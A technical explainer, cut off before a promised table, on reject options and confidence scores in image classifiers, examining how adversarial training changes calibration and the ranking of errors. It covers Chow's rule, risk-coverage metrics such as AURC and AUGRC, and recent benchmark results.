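# Reject options and confidence scores after adversarial training

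## What is a reject option, and how can adversarial training upset it?

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. A reject option lets it decline to answer. Usually, the system gives each prediction a confidence score and answers only if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, or "rejects" the input, which may then go to a person or another model, or receive no further processing. In a neural network, the score is most often the highest class probability. The last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. Some systems instead use the entropy of these probabilities, which grows as the probability spreads over more classes, and reject inputs whose entropy is high.

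Abstention is useful where errors have serious consequences and not every input needs an answer. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gives medical diagnosis and bioinformatics as typical cases. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes a lender that grants loans only to the applicants its model most confidently predicts will repay.

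In adversarial training, a network learns from inputs that an attack algorithm has altered to fool it, so that small malicious changes flip its answer less easily. The training also changes the probabilities that the network produces. Because the reject rule's score comes from those probabilities, a rule that worked beforehand may not work afterward.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived the optimal rule for rejection in two papers, one in 1957 about machines that read printed characters and another in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and a rejection has a loss of d. If the most probable class for an input has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, the chance of being wrong. The system should therefore reject when 1 − p exceeds d, or equivalently when p is below 1 − d. If five rejections are as bad as one error, d is 0.2 and the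 threshold is 0.8. With K classes, the highest class probability is always at least 1/K, so the reject option is pointless if d is above 1 − 1/K, because even a random guess has a lower expected loss than rejecting. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the same rule for cases where some errors are worse than others: reject whenever the expected loss of the best available answer exceeds the loss of rejecting.

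All of this assumes that p is the true probability. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that Chow treated the case where the underlying distributions are fully known, but a neural network only estimates them. Suppose a network outputs 0.85 for a group of inputs on which it is right 60% of the time. With d = 0.2, the rule accepts the whole group, and the average loss is 0.4 per input, twice the loss from rejecting them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. According to *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), deep networks make the estimation even harder.

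The estimated probability only has to fall on the correct side of the rejection threshold, though. With d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

### Coverage, selective risk and the choice of a threshold

Often nobody can put a value on d, the cost of rejecting an input relative to the cost of an error. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a car's autopilot, where setting d means weighing a disengagement against a driving error. Most recent work drops the costs and describes a reject rule by two quantities that anyone can count.

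A selective classifier is a pair (f, g), where f is an ordinary classifier and g is 1 for inputs the system answers and 0 for inputs it rejects. Coverage is the average of g, which is the share of inputs answered. Selective risk is the average loss on the answered inputs, or their error rate if each answer is scored as right or wrong. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage and, if the confidence score is useful, also lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

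Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong. A threshold of 0.8 accepts 800 inputs, and the classifier is wrong on 8 of those. Coverage is 80% and selective risk is 8/800, or 1%, compared with an error rate of 10% without rejection. The 200 rejected inputs contain the other 92 errors, but also 108 inputs that the classifier got right.

A designer can fix a ceiling on selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix a floor on coverage and minimise selective risk; *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out both problems. Franc and colleagues proved that these two problems and Chow's cost-based one share the same form of optimal strategy. That strategy ranks the inputs by expected loss and cuts the list at some point, with a coin toss for ties at the cut. Only the position of the cut depends on the problem. If the designer finds the cut from data instead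 of computing it as 1 − d, the score only has to rank the inputs correctly and need not be a probability.

Setting the threshold requires held-out data, meaning labelled, unaltered ("clean") examples not used in training. Geifman and El-Yaniv sort these examples by score and run a binary search for the threshold. At each candidate threshold, they count the errors among the accepted examples and use the binomial distribution to compute the highest true error rate compatible with that count at a chosen level of certainty. If this upper bound is below the target risk, the search tries a lower threshold; otherwise it tries a higher one. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a network with 93.5% accuracy. They set the threshold on about 5,000 examples and checked it on about 5,000 others. With a target risk of 1% and an allowed failure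 probability of 0.001, the error rate among the accepted fresh examples was 0.92%, at 78.6% coverage.

Each further gain in this kind of safety requires giving up more coverage. In the same experiment, coverage fell by 2.8 points when the target was lowered from 5% to 4%, and by 6.1 points when it was lowered from 2% to 1%. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains why Chow's 1970 analysis would lead us to expect this. The first rejections remove the most doubtful cases, and each further one removes less error.

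The guarantee requires the held-out examples and the later inputs to come independently from the same distribution, and an attacker who alters inputs breaks this condition. The guarantee also applies only to one particular network, so anyone who retrains the network, adversarially or otherwise, has to set the threshold again.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the facts: among all predictions with a score of 0.7, 70% are correct. The common measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into groups by score, takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

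ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |a_b − s_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, a_b their accuracy, s_b their average score, and n the total number of predictions. A group with an average score of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8 has a gap of 0.1.

Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct miscalibrated confidence scores. It divides every logit by a single positive number T, fitted on held-out data, before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. The predicted label doesn't change, because the largest logit stays the largest.

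Ranking is how well the score places wrong predictions below correct ones, whatever the size of the numbers. It is separate from calibration, and a score can have either property without the other. For example, a classifier that is right 90% of the time and gives every prediction a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. Another classifier with the same accuracy might give 0.52 to every correct prediction and 0.51 to every wrong one. Its ECE would be between 0.38 and 0.48, depending on how the predictions are grouped, but a threshold of 0.515 would remove every error and keep every correct answer.

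Recalibration therefore cannot do much for a reject rule whose designer sets the threshold from data. As Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores accepts exactly the same inputs at any given coverage, so the selective risk stays the same. Temperature scaling always preserves the order when there are two classes, but can change it when there are three or more. Suppose that on input A the runner-up class trails the top logit by 1 and the third class by 10, while on input B both rivals trail by 1.6. At T = 1 the scores are 0.73 for A and 0.71 for B, but at T = 0.5 they are 0.88 and 0.92, so B now ranks higher. In practice such swaps matter little. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Temperature scaling improved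 the ECE of all three but hardly moved them closer to the risk-coverage curve of a perfect ordering. Averaging five independently trained networks narrowed that gap far more, because it reorders the predictions.

Three summary numbers for ranking are common in the literature. AUROC, used here only for detecting a model's own mistakes, is the chance that a random correct prediction has a higher score than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. It does not measure how many mistakes there are. AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or the average selective risk over all coverages. AUGRC instead averages, over all coverages, the share of *all* inputs that are both accepted and wrong. In the example of 1,000 inputs, this share is 8/1,000, or 0.8%, at the threshold of 0.8. Lower is better for both AURC and AUGRC.

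Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, introduced AUGRC because AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors. A short calculation shows the size of the effect. Among 1,000 predictions, an error at the very top of the order adds nearly eleven times as much to AURC as an error in the middle, since it makes the selective risk 100% when the system accepts one input, 50% when it accepts two, and so on down. In AUGRC the top error counts twice as much as the middle one. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the change of metric altered the three best scores on five of them. They also derived a formula that shows what AUGRC consists of, with acc for accuracy:

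AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

The first term measures the penalty for ranking errors badly, and the second measures the penalty for having errors at all. In the example, accuracy is 0.9. If the order within the accepted group and within the rejected group is random, AUROC is 0.90 and AUGRC is 0.014. A perfect ranking of all the inputs would give an AUGRC of 0.005, and a completely random ranking would give 0.05.

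### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues gave one of the earliest demonstrations, changing images in ways a person can barely see. The attacker usually works within a stated limit, and a common limit for images lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

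Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of ( maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) )

Here x is an input with correct label y, δ is the change to x, ε is the maximum size of δ, and L is the loss. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss (the inner maximum), and the defender trains the model to minimize that maximum loss (the outer minimum). The resulting model is called a robust model, and its accuracy on attacked inputs is its robust accuracy.

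Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation, most often projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack starts from a random point within the limit, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moves back inside the limit if necessary, and repeats. Testing with a weak attack makes a fragile model look robust, so researchers report results under AutoAttack, a fixed collection of strong attacks with no settings to tune. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the plain version of adversarial training and measured 85.1% accuracy on clean images and 51.6% under AutoAttack.

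Of 1,000 attacked inputs, this model gets about 484 wrong. A reject rule with 80% coverage rejects only 200, so it accepts at least 284 errors even if its ranking is perfect. The training objective also adds up losses for each input separately, with no term that compares the scores of different inputs, even though ranking depends on such comparisons. Sournac and colleagues observe that adversarial training aims for correct labels within the limit but does not explicitly require wrong predictions to become uncertain. Robust accuracy counts only labels, so it cannot show whether wrong predictions have become uncertain.

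### Three ways for a working rule to fail

Suppose the rule with 80% coverage and 1% selective risk was set on an ordinary network. The table shows what might follow, using invented but consistent counts. Every row has 1,000 inputs and 100 wrong predictions, so accuracy stays at 90% and only the scores differ.

| Situation | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
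| Original network, threshold 0.8 | 800 | 8 | 80% | 1% |
| Scores shrink but keep their order, threshold 0.8 | 300 | 1 | 30% | 0.3% |
| The same shrunken scores, new threshold 0.6 | 800 | 8 | 80% | 1% |
| Order scrambled, new threshold for 80% coverage | 800 | 40 | 80% | 5% |
| Original network under attack, threshold 0.8 | 800 | 40 | 80% | 5% |

Robust models tend to be under-confident, and in the simplest case every score falls while the order stays the same. The old threshold then rejects 700 inputs instead of 200. Selective risk (the error rate among accepted answers) improves, so a team that watches only that number will not notice the problem, even though the people who handle rejected cases have three and a half times as many. If the scores rose instead, the old threshold would let through more errors. Either way, the system has moved to a different point on the same risk-coverage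 curve, and a new threshold moves it back. The designer can restore a target coverage with a fresh sample of scores and no labels, but needs labelled examples to restore a target risk. Someone who uses Chow's rule with a known cost d can instead keep the threshold at 1 − d and recalibrate the scores.

If adversarial training scrambles the order of the scores, the network makes as many mistakes as before, but more of them have high scores. At 80% coverage, the accepted set contains 40 errors instead of 8. AUROC falls from 0.90 to about 0.72, again assuming random order within each group, and AUGRC rises from 0.014 to 0.030. The designer may be able to get back to 1% selective risk by accepting far fewer inputs, but no threshold will give 1% at 80% coverage. If the order were entirely random, about 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong at every threshold. Order-preserving recalibration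 can't fix a scrambled order, so the designer needs a different score or a different way of training.

**An attacker can change individual scores.** The rule can fail in use even if the threshold is right and the scores correctly order all the designer's clean examples. Suppose an attacker who can alter incoming inputs raises the scores of 32 of the 92 rejected errors above 0.8 and lowers the scores of 32 correct answers below it. Galil and El-Yaniv showed that such changes need not alter any predicted label. Accuracy then stays at 90% and coverage at 80%, so monitoring those two numbers would not reveal the attack, but selective risk rises from 1% to 5%. The counts are the same as for the scrambled order, but the cause lies outside the clean data, so refitting the threshold on that data would give 0.8 again. Detecting the weakness requires a test in which the attacker targets the score as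 well as the label.

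## Does adversarial training make confidence better calibrated?

Adversarial training lowers a classifier's confidence. This could improve the calibration of an overconfident network, but most robust image classifiers end up underconfident, with scores on ordinary inputs well below their accuracy. Some researchers report that robust models are better calibrated, but much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things.

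### Under-confidence in published robust models

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) tested the calibration of robust networks from many research groups. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust models by their accuracy under strong attacks and offers many of them for download. For each CIFAR-10 model, they computed the ECE and then searched for the temperature that minimized it. A best temperature below 1 means that the model was under-confident, because sharpening its probabilities improved its calibration.

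One comparison included an ordinary network and networks defended against changes of up to 8 per colour value. Only two were over-confident, and one of them was the ordinary network. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the defended networks averaged 21%, compared with 4% for the ordinary network.

One model had an ECE of 70%. Its accuracy was 85%, so its average score must have been about 0.15. The lowest possible score with ten classes is 0.10, and a threshold of 0.8 would reject almost every input. Adversarial training is probably not the main cause of these low scores. The network normalises its internal features and last-layer weights, and Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, also found unusually low confidence in a normally trained network of the same design.

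The other over-confident model was a robust one from Ding and colleagues. Their method tries to maximize the distance between each training input and the boundary between classes, whereas the usual method defends every input up to the same fixed limit. A second method of this kind also produced an over-confident model when Croce and colleagues examined networks defended against a different type of change, limited by its total (Euclidean) size. Most of the other networks in that group were under-confident, but one had a lower ECE than the ordinary network, 1.4% against 3.7%. A network can therefore be robust without being under-confident, although the two usually occur together.

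The ECE alone can't show whether a model is over-confident or under-confident, because it uses the absolute size of each gap. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, therefore used a signed version. In the notation of the ECE formula above, with a_b for the accuracy and s_b for the score of group b, it is

signed ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × (a_b − s_b)

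A positive value means under-confidence. (The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, but its results follow the convention used here.) Without the absolute values, the sum is the overall accuracy minus the average score, apart from small rounding effects. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel, so a model can have a signed ECE of zero and still be badly calibrated. A large positive or negative value does prove bad calibration, because the ordinary ECE is always at least as large as its absolute value.

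Ledda and colleagues measured calibration for 23 robust models from RobustBench, using 8,000 test images per dataset. On clean images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models were under-confident, and the average signed ECE was 0.19. For ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, 7 of the 8 models were under-confident, and the average was about 0.12. The two exceptions both had a signed ECE of −0.01, close to neutral.

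The most under-confident CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 86% and a signed ECE of 0.39, so its average score was about 0.47. With that average, at most about half of its inputs can have scores of 0.8 or above. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore reject about half of all inputs or more, although the model classifies 86% of them correctly.

Under-confidence also varies widely between training recipes. Two of the CIFAR-10 models share the same large architecture and have robust accuracies of 66% and 71%, but their signed ECEs are 0.09 and 0.27. Models that look similar on the leaderboard can therefore need quite different thresholds.

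### Why training against an attacker lowers the scores

Ledda and colleagues offer an explanation for the case of two classes, A and B. Suppose that inputs like x belong to A with probability z, and that the network outputs α as the probability of A and 1 − α as the probability of B. In ordinary training, the average loss on these inputs is

−z log α − (1 − z) log(1 − α)

This is lowest when α = z, so an ideally trained network reports the true probability.

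Now add an attacker who knows the correct label and can take an amount β of probability away from it. If the label is A, the attacker reduces the probability of A from α to α − β. If the label is B, the attacker reduces the probability of B from 1 − α to 1 − α − β. The average loss becomes

−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

To find the best α, set the derivative to zero:

z / (α − β) = (1 − z) / (1 − α − β)

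Multiplying out and collecting the terms in α gives

α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the output is 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.74. The network should output less than 0.9 because giving A a probability of 0.9 would leave B with only 0.1, and the attacker could remove all of it. The loss would then have no upper limit in the tenth of cases where the label is B.

If rejecting an input has a loss of 0.2, Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold at 0.8, so this input would be accepted at a confidence of 0.9 but is rejected at 0.74. The rejection is a mistake because answering has an expected loss of 0.1, half the loss of rejecting.

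The formula can also be written as

α − ½ = (1 − 2β) × (z − ½)

In this form, the attack pulls every output towards one half by the same proportion. With β = 0.2, the distance from one half shrinks to 60% of its original value. Even an input almost certain to belong to A gets a score just under 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 rejects practically everything. Moving the threshold to 0.68 restores the original rule exactly, because 0.68 is the output for an input with z = 0.8.

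This repair works because β is the same for every input. As long as β is below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2β is positive, and an input with a higher true probability still gets a higher score. The order can change if some inputs are easier to attack than others. For example, if one input has z = 0.9 and β = 0.3, and another has z = 0.8 and β = 0.1, their outputs are 0.66 and 0.74. A threshold of 0.7 then rejects the first prediction, even though it is more likely to be correct, and accepts the second.

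The result depends on strong assumptions. There are only two classes, and the training data are so plentiful that the only uncertainty left is in the labels. The attacker is equally strong against both labels, and its small changes to the input don't alter the true probability z. Training also has to reach an equilibrium in which no further adjustment helps. In a real network, β isn't fixed, because it depends on the weights that training adjusts. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is limited to two classes and to equilibrium, and present it as a guide rather than a full account.

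The explanation has another gap. If an input's label is never in doubt, z is exactly 1 and the second term of the loss disappears. The remaining term, −log(α − β), is lowest at α = 1, so the loss does not push the network toward lower confidence. The argument therefore works only if there is some ambiguity in the labels, and a clear photograph of a ship is unlikely to have much.

Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. Adversarial training fits the model's probabilities to attacked inputs, which it often gets wrong, and some of the resulting low confidence carries over to clean inputs, which it usually gets right. The figures from Ledda and colleagues partly support this. Subtracting the signed ECE from the clean accuracy gives each CIFAR-10 model's average confidence on clean images. For eight of the 15 models, this average is within eight percentage points of the model's accuracy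 under attack. For the other seven, it is at least 13 points above that accuracy, so the low confidence carries over only partly, and the amount varies widely between models.

### Why some researchers found better calibration

Grabinski and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from a larger comparison. They collected 71 robust networks from RobustBench, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and compared each with an ordinary network of the same architecture. They trained the ordinary CIFAR networks themselves, without attacks or extra data, even if the robust counterpart had used extra data, so a difference within a pair may come partly from the data.

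On clean CIFAR-10 images, the reported mean ECE is 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. The gap is similar on attacked images. Taken at face value, these figures mean that adversarial training removes most of the calibration error.

However, 0.67 can't be an ECE as usually defined. Most of these ordinary networks had an accuracy near 95% on clean images. If a network is over-confident in every group of predictions, its ECE equals its average score minus its accuracy. The average score can't exceed 1, so the ECE of these networks can't exceed about 0.05. Even with 76% accuracy, like the weakest of the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that the paper lists by name, a network's ECE couldn't exceed 0.24. Croce and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.04 for their ordinary network, which is consistent with these limits.

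The paper's definition of ECE may be part of the reason. It raises each group's gap to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root, but the tables don't give the value of p. Ordinary ECE uses p = 1, and larger values give more weight to the worst groups. For an over-confident network with 95% accuracy, the maximum ECE is 0.05 to the power 1/p, which is 0.22 for p = 2. To reach 0.67, p would have to be about 7.5 or more. But a large p should also raise the robust models' ECE, which is already close to the 21% that Croce and colleagues found with the ordinary formula. It is unclear what the 0.67 measures, so it isn't good evidence that adversarial training lowers ordinary ECE.

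The narrower claim in the paper's title, that robust models are less over-confident, is better supported. Grabinski and colleagues define over-confidence as the average score on wrong predictions, and under-confidence as the average of 1 minus the score on correct predictions. Robust models had lower over-confidence throughout. But this measure falls whenever all the scores fall, even if they were already too low, so a model that gave every input the lowest possible score would have the least over-confidence.

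An invented example shows how a robust model can be less over-confident and worse calibrated at the same time:

| Model | Accuracy | Average score when right | Average score when wrong | Average score overall | Accuracy minus average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| Robust | 85% | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.68 | +0.17 |

The robust model is far less confident in its wrong answers than the ordinary model (0.45 against 0.80). But wrong answers are a small minority for both models, and the robust model is under-confident on the 85% of inputs it gets right, which outweighs the improvement on the rest. Its ECE is at least 0.17, while the ordinary model's could be as low as 0.02. Grabinski and colleagues add that robust models are consistently less over-confident than ordinary ones but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

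Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) studied 326 ImageNet models in *Beyond Accuracy*. They first repeated the comparison with three older convolutional architectures of the kind that Grabinski and colleagues had used for ImageNet. The average ECE was 0.2722 for the ordinary networks and 0.0876 for the robust ones, which agrees with the earlier finding. They then compared 11 pairs that also included newer convolutional networks and transformers. This time the robust models had the higher calibration error, 0.0068 against 0.0056, and the team concluded that adversarial training impairs calibration across a broad set of models.

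The second result is significant only at the 20% level, so chance could easily have produced it. Across all 326 models, the team found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error.

The two comparisons also use different measures, which is why the second pair of numbers is much smaller. The first uses the ECE, while the second uses the geometric mean of the ECE and an "adaptive" calibration error, which is computed separately for each of the 1,000 classes and tends to be tiny. For example, an ECE of 0.04 and an adaptive error of 0.0008 have a geometric mean of about 0.0057.

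Hesse and colleagues attribute the reversal to the broader choice of models, but the change of measure may be enough to cause it. They also list the combined error for individual models, including two of the three older architectures. The ordinary version has the lower error in both cases, at 0.0021 against 0.0037 for ResNet-50 and 0.0023 against 0.0027 for a wider variant. The direction therefore reverses for these two architectures even without newer networks in the comparison.

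The ECE of 0.2722 for the ordinary networks also looks doubtful. The paper lists accuracies of about 70%, 76% and 78% for these three networks. Even if all three gave every prediction a confidence score of 1, their ECEs would average only about 0.25, so over-confidence can't explain the reported figure. Either the networks were under-confident, or they were not the versions with the listed accuracies, or the calculation differs from the usual one. The figure for the robust networks is more plausible, since Ledda and colleagues found signed ECEs of 0.11 and 0.08 for two robust networks of the same origin.

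The choice of models probably matters as well. In the ImageNet results of Ledda and colleagues, the four older residual networks had signed ECEs between −0.01 and 0.11, while the four newer networks, two transformers and two modern convolutional networks, had signed ECEs between 0.16 and 0.19. Robust models will therefore look more under-confident in a set with many newer architectures. The study can't show how much adversarial training changed these networks, since it has no ordinarily trained versions of them.

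On CIFAR-10, the evidence shows fairly clearly that adversarial training worsens calibration on clean images, at least before any correction. The effect on ImageNet is unsettled, because the published comparisons vary with the measure used and contain figures that are hard to reconcile.

### What temperature scaling repairs

Robust models are mostly miscalibrated in the same direction, so a single correction helps a lot. Croce and colleagues found that temperature scaling greatly reduced the difference in ECE between robust and ordinary CIFAR-10 models but didn't eliminate it.

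The two-class formula suggests one reason. Suppose that β is 0.2 for every input, and choose the temperature that brings the output of 0.74 back to its true value of 0.9. This temperature is about 0.476. The same temperature then gives slightly wrong results for other inputs:

| True probability | Output after adversarial training | Output after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
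| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

The model is now overconfident on the doubtful input and underconfident on the nearly certain one. Even in this idealised case, a single temperature can't reverse the way adversarial training compressed the probabilities. If β varies between inputs, the errors will be larger. With two classes, temperature scaling also can't undo a reversal like the one between 0.66 and 0.74.

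The correction matters mainly to someone who keeps Chow's threshold of 1 − d, since a designer who sets the threshold from data can refit it. In the table, a threshold of 0.8 would reject all three inputs before the correction. After the correction, it would correctly reject only the first.

The correction can also worsen calibration on attacked inputs. The designer normally fits the temperature on clean examples, so the sharpened scores match the accuracy on clean inputs. The CIFAR-10 network of Sournac and colleagues has 85.1% accuracy on clean images and 51.6% under attack. After a perfect correction, its average score on clean images would be about 0.85, and it would be over-confident on attacked images unless the attack also lowered the average score to about 0.52. Under-confidence gives some protection against this, but sharpening the probabilities removes it. Ledda and colleagues found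 that many robust models stayed under-confident even when an attacker tried to raise their scores.

### Easily attacked inputs and training for both goals

The corrections so far have treated every input alike. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin and colleagues (2021) measured how easily an attacker could change an ordinary network's answer on each input. The network's confidence was least reliable on the inputs that were easiest to attack. An average over the whole test set hides this because the many inputs that are hard to attack dominate it.

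Qin and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the training labels. Ordinary training sets the target probability of the correct class to 1. Label smoothing lowers this target slightly and spreads the rest over the other classes, which discourages extreme scores. Qin and colleagues smooth the labels more for inputs that are easier to attack, so the network learns to give lower confidence scores mainly where its confidence had been least reliable. The method uses the attack only to decide how much to smooth each example's label, and doesn't train on the attacked inputs.

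Other researchers change the loss or the training inputs. Tomani and Buettner (2021) added a term to the training loss that penalises miscalibration on adversarial inputs. Obadinma and colleagues (2024) trained on inputs that an attack had altered to make the confidence as wrong as possible, so that training would address miscalibration as well as wrong labels. Croce and colleagues also recommend addressing calibration during robust training, because temperature scaling afterwards leaves some of the calibration error.

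Changing the network's architecture may also help. Grabinski and colleagues examined robust networks with an improved method of downsampling, which shrinks the image representation between layers. These networks kept high scores on correct predictions and gave lower scores to wrong ones, while a comparable robust network with standard downsampling had more widely spread scores. A network with a learnable activation function, the non-linear operation applied within each layer, showed a similar pattern. However, only one model in their collection had such a function, which they call a sparse basis for conclusions.

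The work of Qin and colleagues is also relevant to the two-class formula, in which inputs that are easier to attack have a larger β and lose more confidence. In the earlier example, the safer prediction was easier to attack, so the order of the two scores reversed. If the riskier prediction is easier to attack, the scores move further apart. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1 the output is 0.82, and with z = 0.8 and β = 0.3 it is 0.62. The gap doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, which makes it easier to place a threshold between the scores. Unequal attack strength can therefore help or harm a reject rule, depending on whether the inputs that are easy to attack are also the ones the model tends to get wrong.

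## Does the score still rank mistakes below correct answers?

A designer can correct for lower confidence scores, but changing the threshold can't fix scores that are in the wrong order. In a July 2026 benchmark, Sournac and colleagues compared how well confidence scores rank mistakes below correct answers after different kinds of adversarial training. Most mistakes still scored below most correct answers. However, a training method that gives better resistance to attacks can give a worse ranking, and the standard attack makes the ranking look better than it is.

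### How the benchmark compares training methods

The benchmark covers six existing methods. Plain adversarial training (AT) fits the network to the correct labels of attacked images. TRADES fits it to the correct labels of clean images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's probabilities. IKL-AT keeps this structure but measures the change with a different formula. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) disturbs both the network's weights and its inputs during training. The benchmark includes AWP combined with AT (AT-AWP) and with TRADES (TRADES-AWP). TRADES-EMFF extends TRADES with components that model uncertainty.

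Sournac and colleagues trained a large network, WideResNet-34-10, and a smaller one, PreActResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used four kinds of data augmentation, which randomly alters training images to add variety. "Basic" augmentation makes mild, standard changes, Cutout hides part of each image, AutoAugment applies learned combinations of changes, and AugMix blends several altered copies of an image. They ran every experiment with three random seeds and reported the means. Only the results for the large network include TRADES-EMFF.

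The main attack is AutoAttack, which can change each colour value by at most 8, and PGD with 20 or 100 steps serves as a check. For the six existing methods, the confidence score is the entropy of the class probabilities.

The benchmark includes no ordinarily trained network, so it can show which adversarial training method best ranks mistakes below correct answers, but not how much adversarial training itself changed the ranking.

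The training settings also differ between methods, although the paper states that only the training objective and its own coefficients vary. IKL-AT uses a learning rate of 0.2 that falls smoothly, while plain adversarial training uses a rate of 0.1 that falls in steps. IKL-AT also includes weight perturbation. A difference between these two methods may therefore have causes other than the loss.

### Robust accuracy and selective performance

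Sournac and colleagues report each method's average accuracy and average AUGRC (in percent, lower is better) over clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10 with the large network, IKL-AT has a higher average accuracy than plain adversarial training (69.90% against 68.05%) but a slightly worse AUGRC (8.00% against 7.85%). TRADES-AWP does best on both, with 70.29% and 7.68%.

The paper calls the correlation between the two averages weak. Across the six methods, the coefficient works out to about −0.4, where −1 would mean that AUGRC falls linearly as accuracy rises. Six points are too few to estimate it precisely.

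Robust accuracy and AUGRC are much more closely related on attacked images alone. With basic augmentation, their correlation under AutoAttack is about −0.9. The paper describes IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP as strong in robust accuracy but comparatively weak in AUGRC here, yet its table lists them with the two lowest (best) AUGRC values of the six, 11.27% and 11.26%.

The smaller network is a better example of the mismatch. With basic augmentation, IKL-AT has a robust accuracy of 50.94%, compared with 48.12% for plain adversarial training, but its AUGRC under attack is no better (14.51% against 14.44%).

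Someone running a reject rule may care more about coverage, the share of inputs the system can answer at an acceptable error rate. For large networks trained on CIFAR-10 with AugMix, the paper reports coverage at 5% risk under AutoAttack of 0.26 for TRADES-AWP, 0.23 for IKL-AT and 0.18 for TRADES-EMFF, all existing methods.

The paper does not state whether these figures use selective risk or generalised risk. Selective risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of accepted inputs. Generalised risk, which AUGRC averages, divides by the number of all inputs instead.

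The figures fit selective risk. If IKL-AT had a generalised risk of 5% at 23% coverage, about 22% of its accepted answers (5 of every 23) would be wrong. That many errors among the most confident predictions would make its AUROC of 0.91 under this attack hard to reach.

If the figures do refer to selective risk, IKL-AT answers about 22% of all attacked images correctly and about 1% wrongly. With a perfect ranking, it could answer 58%, which includes the 55.4% it classifies correctly and enough errors to make up 5% of the accepted answers. The maximum is 55% for TRADES-AWP and 53% for TRADES-EMFF. All three methods therefore lose more than half of the coverage their accuracy would allow. IKL-AT has higher robust accuracy than TRADES-AWP in this setting but lower coverage.

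### Separating ranking from accuracy

The AUGRC formula from Traub and colleagues separates the number of mistakes from their ranking. With e for the error rate, it becomes

AUGRC = e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC) + e²/2

To see why, pick two inputs at random, A and B, and use B's score as the threshold. B is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, so a random B amounts to averaging over all coverages. AUGRC is therefore the probability that A is wrong and scores higher than B. This can happen in two ways:

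- **B is wrong too.** Both inputs are wrong with probability e², and A has the higher score half the time. This contributes e²/2.
- **B is correct.** A is wrong and B is correct with probability e(1 − e), and A then has the higher score with probability 1 − AUROC. This contributes e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC).

Only e²/2 is independent of the ranking. Solving for AUROC gives

AUROC = 1 − (AUGRC − e²/2) / (e(1 − e))

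Plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with the large network and basic augmentation, has an accuracy of 51.63% under AutoAttack, so e is 0.4837 and e²/2 is 0.1170. The published AUGRC is 0.1232, so the ranking part is 0.0062. Dividing that by e(1 − e), which is 0.2497, gives 0.025, so AUROC is 0.975. The table shows the same calculation for IKL-AT and for clean images, with AUGRC and its two parts in percent.

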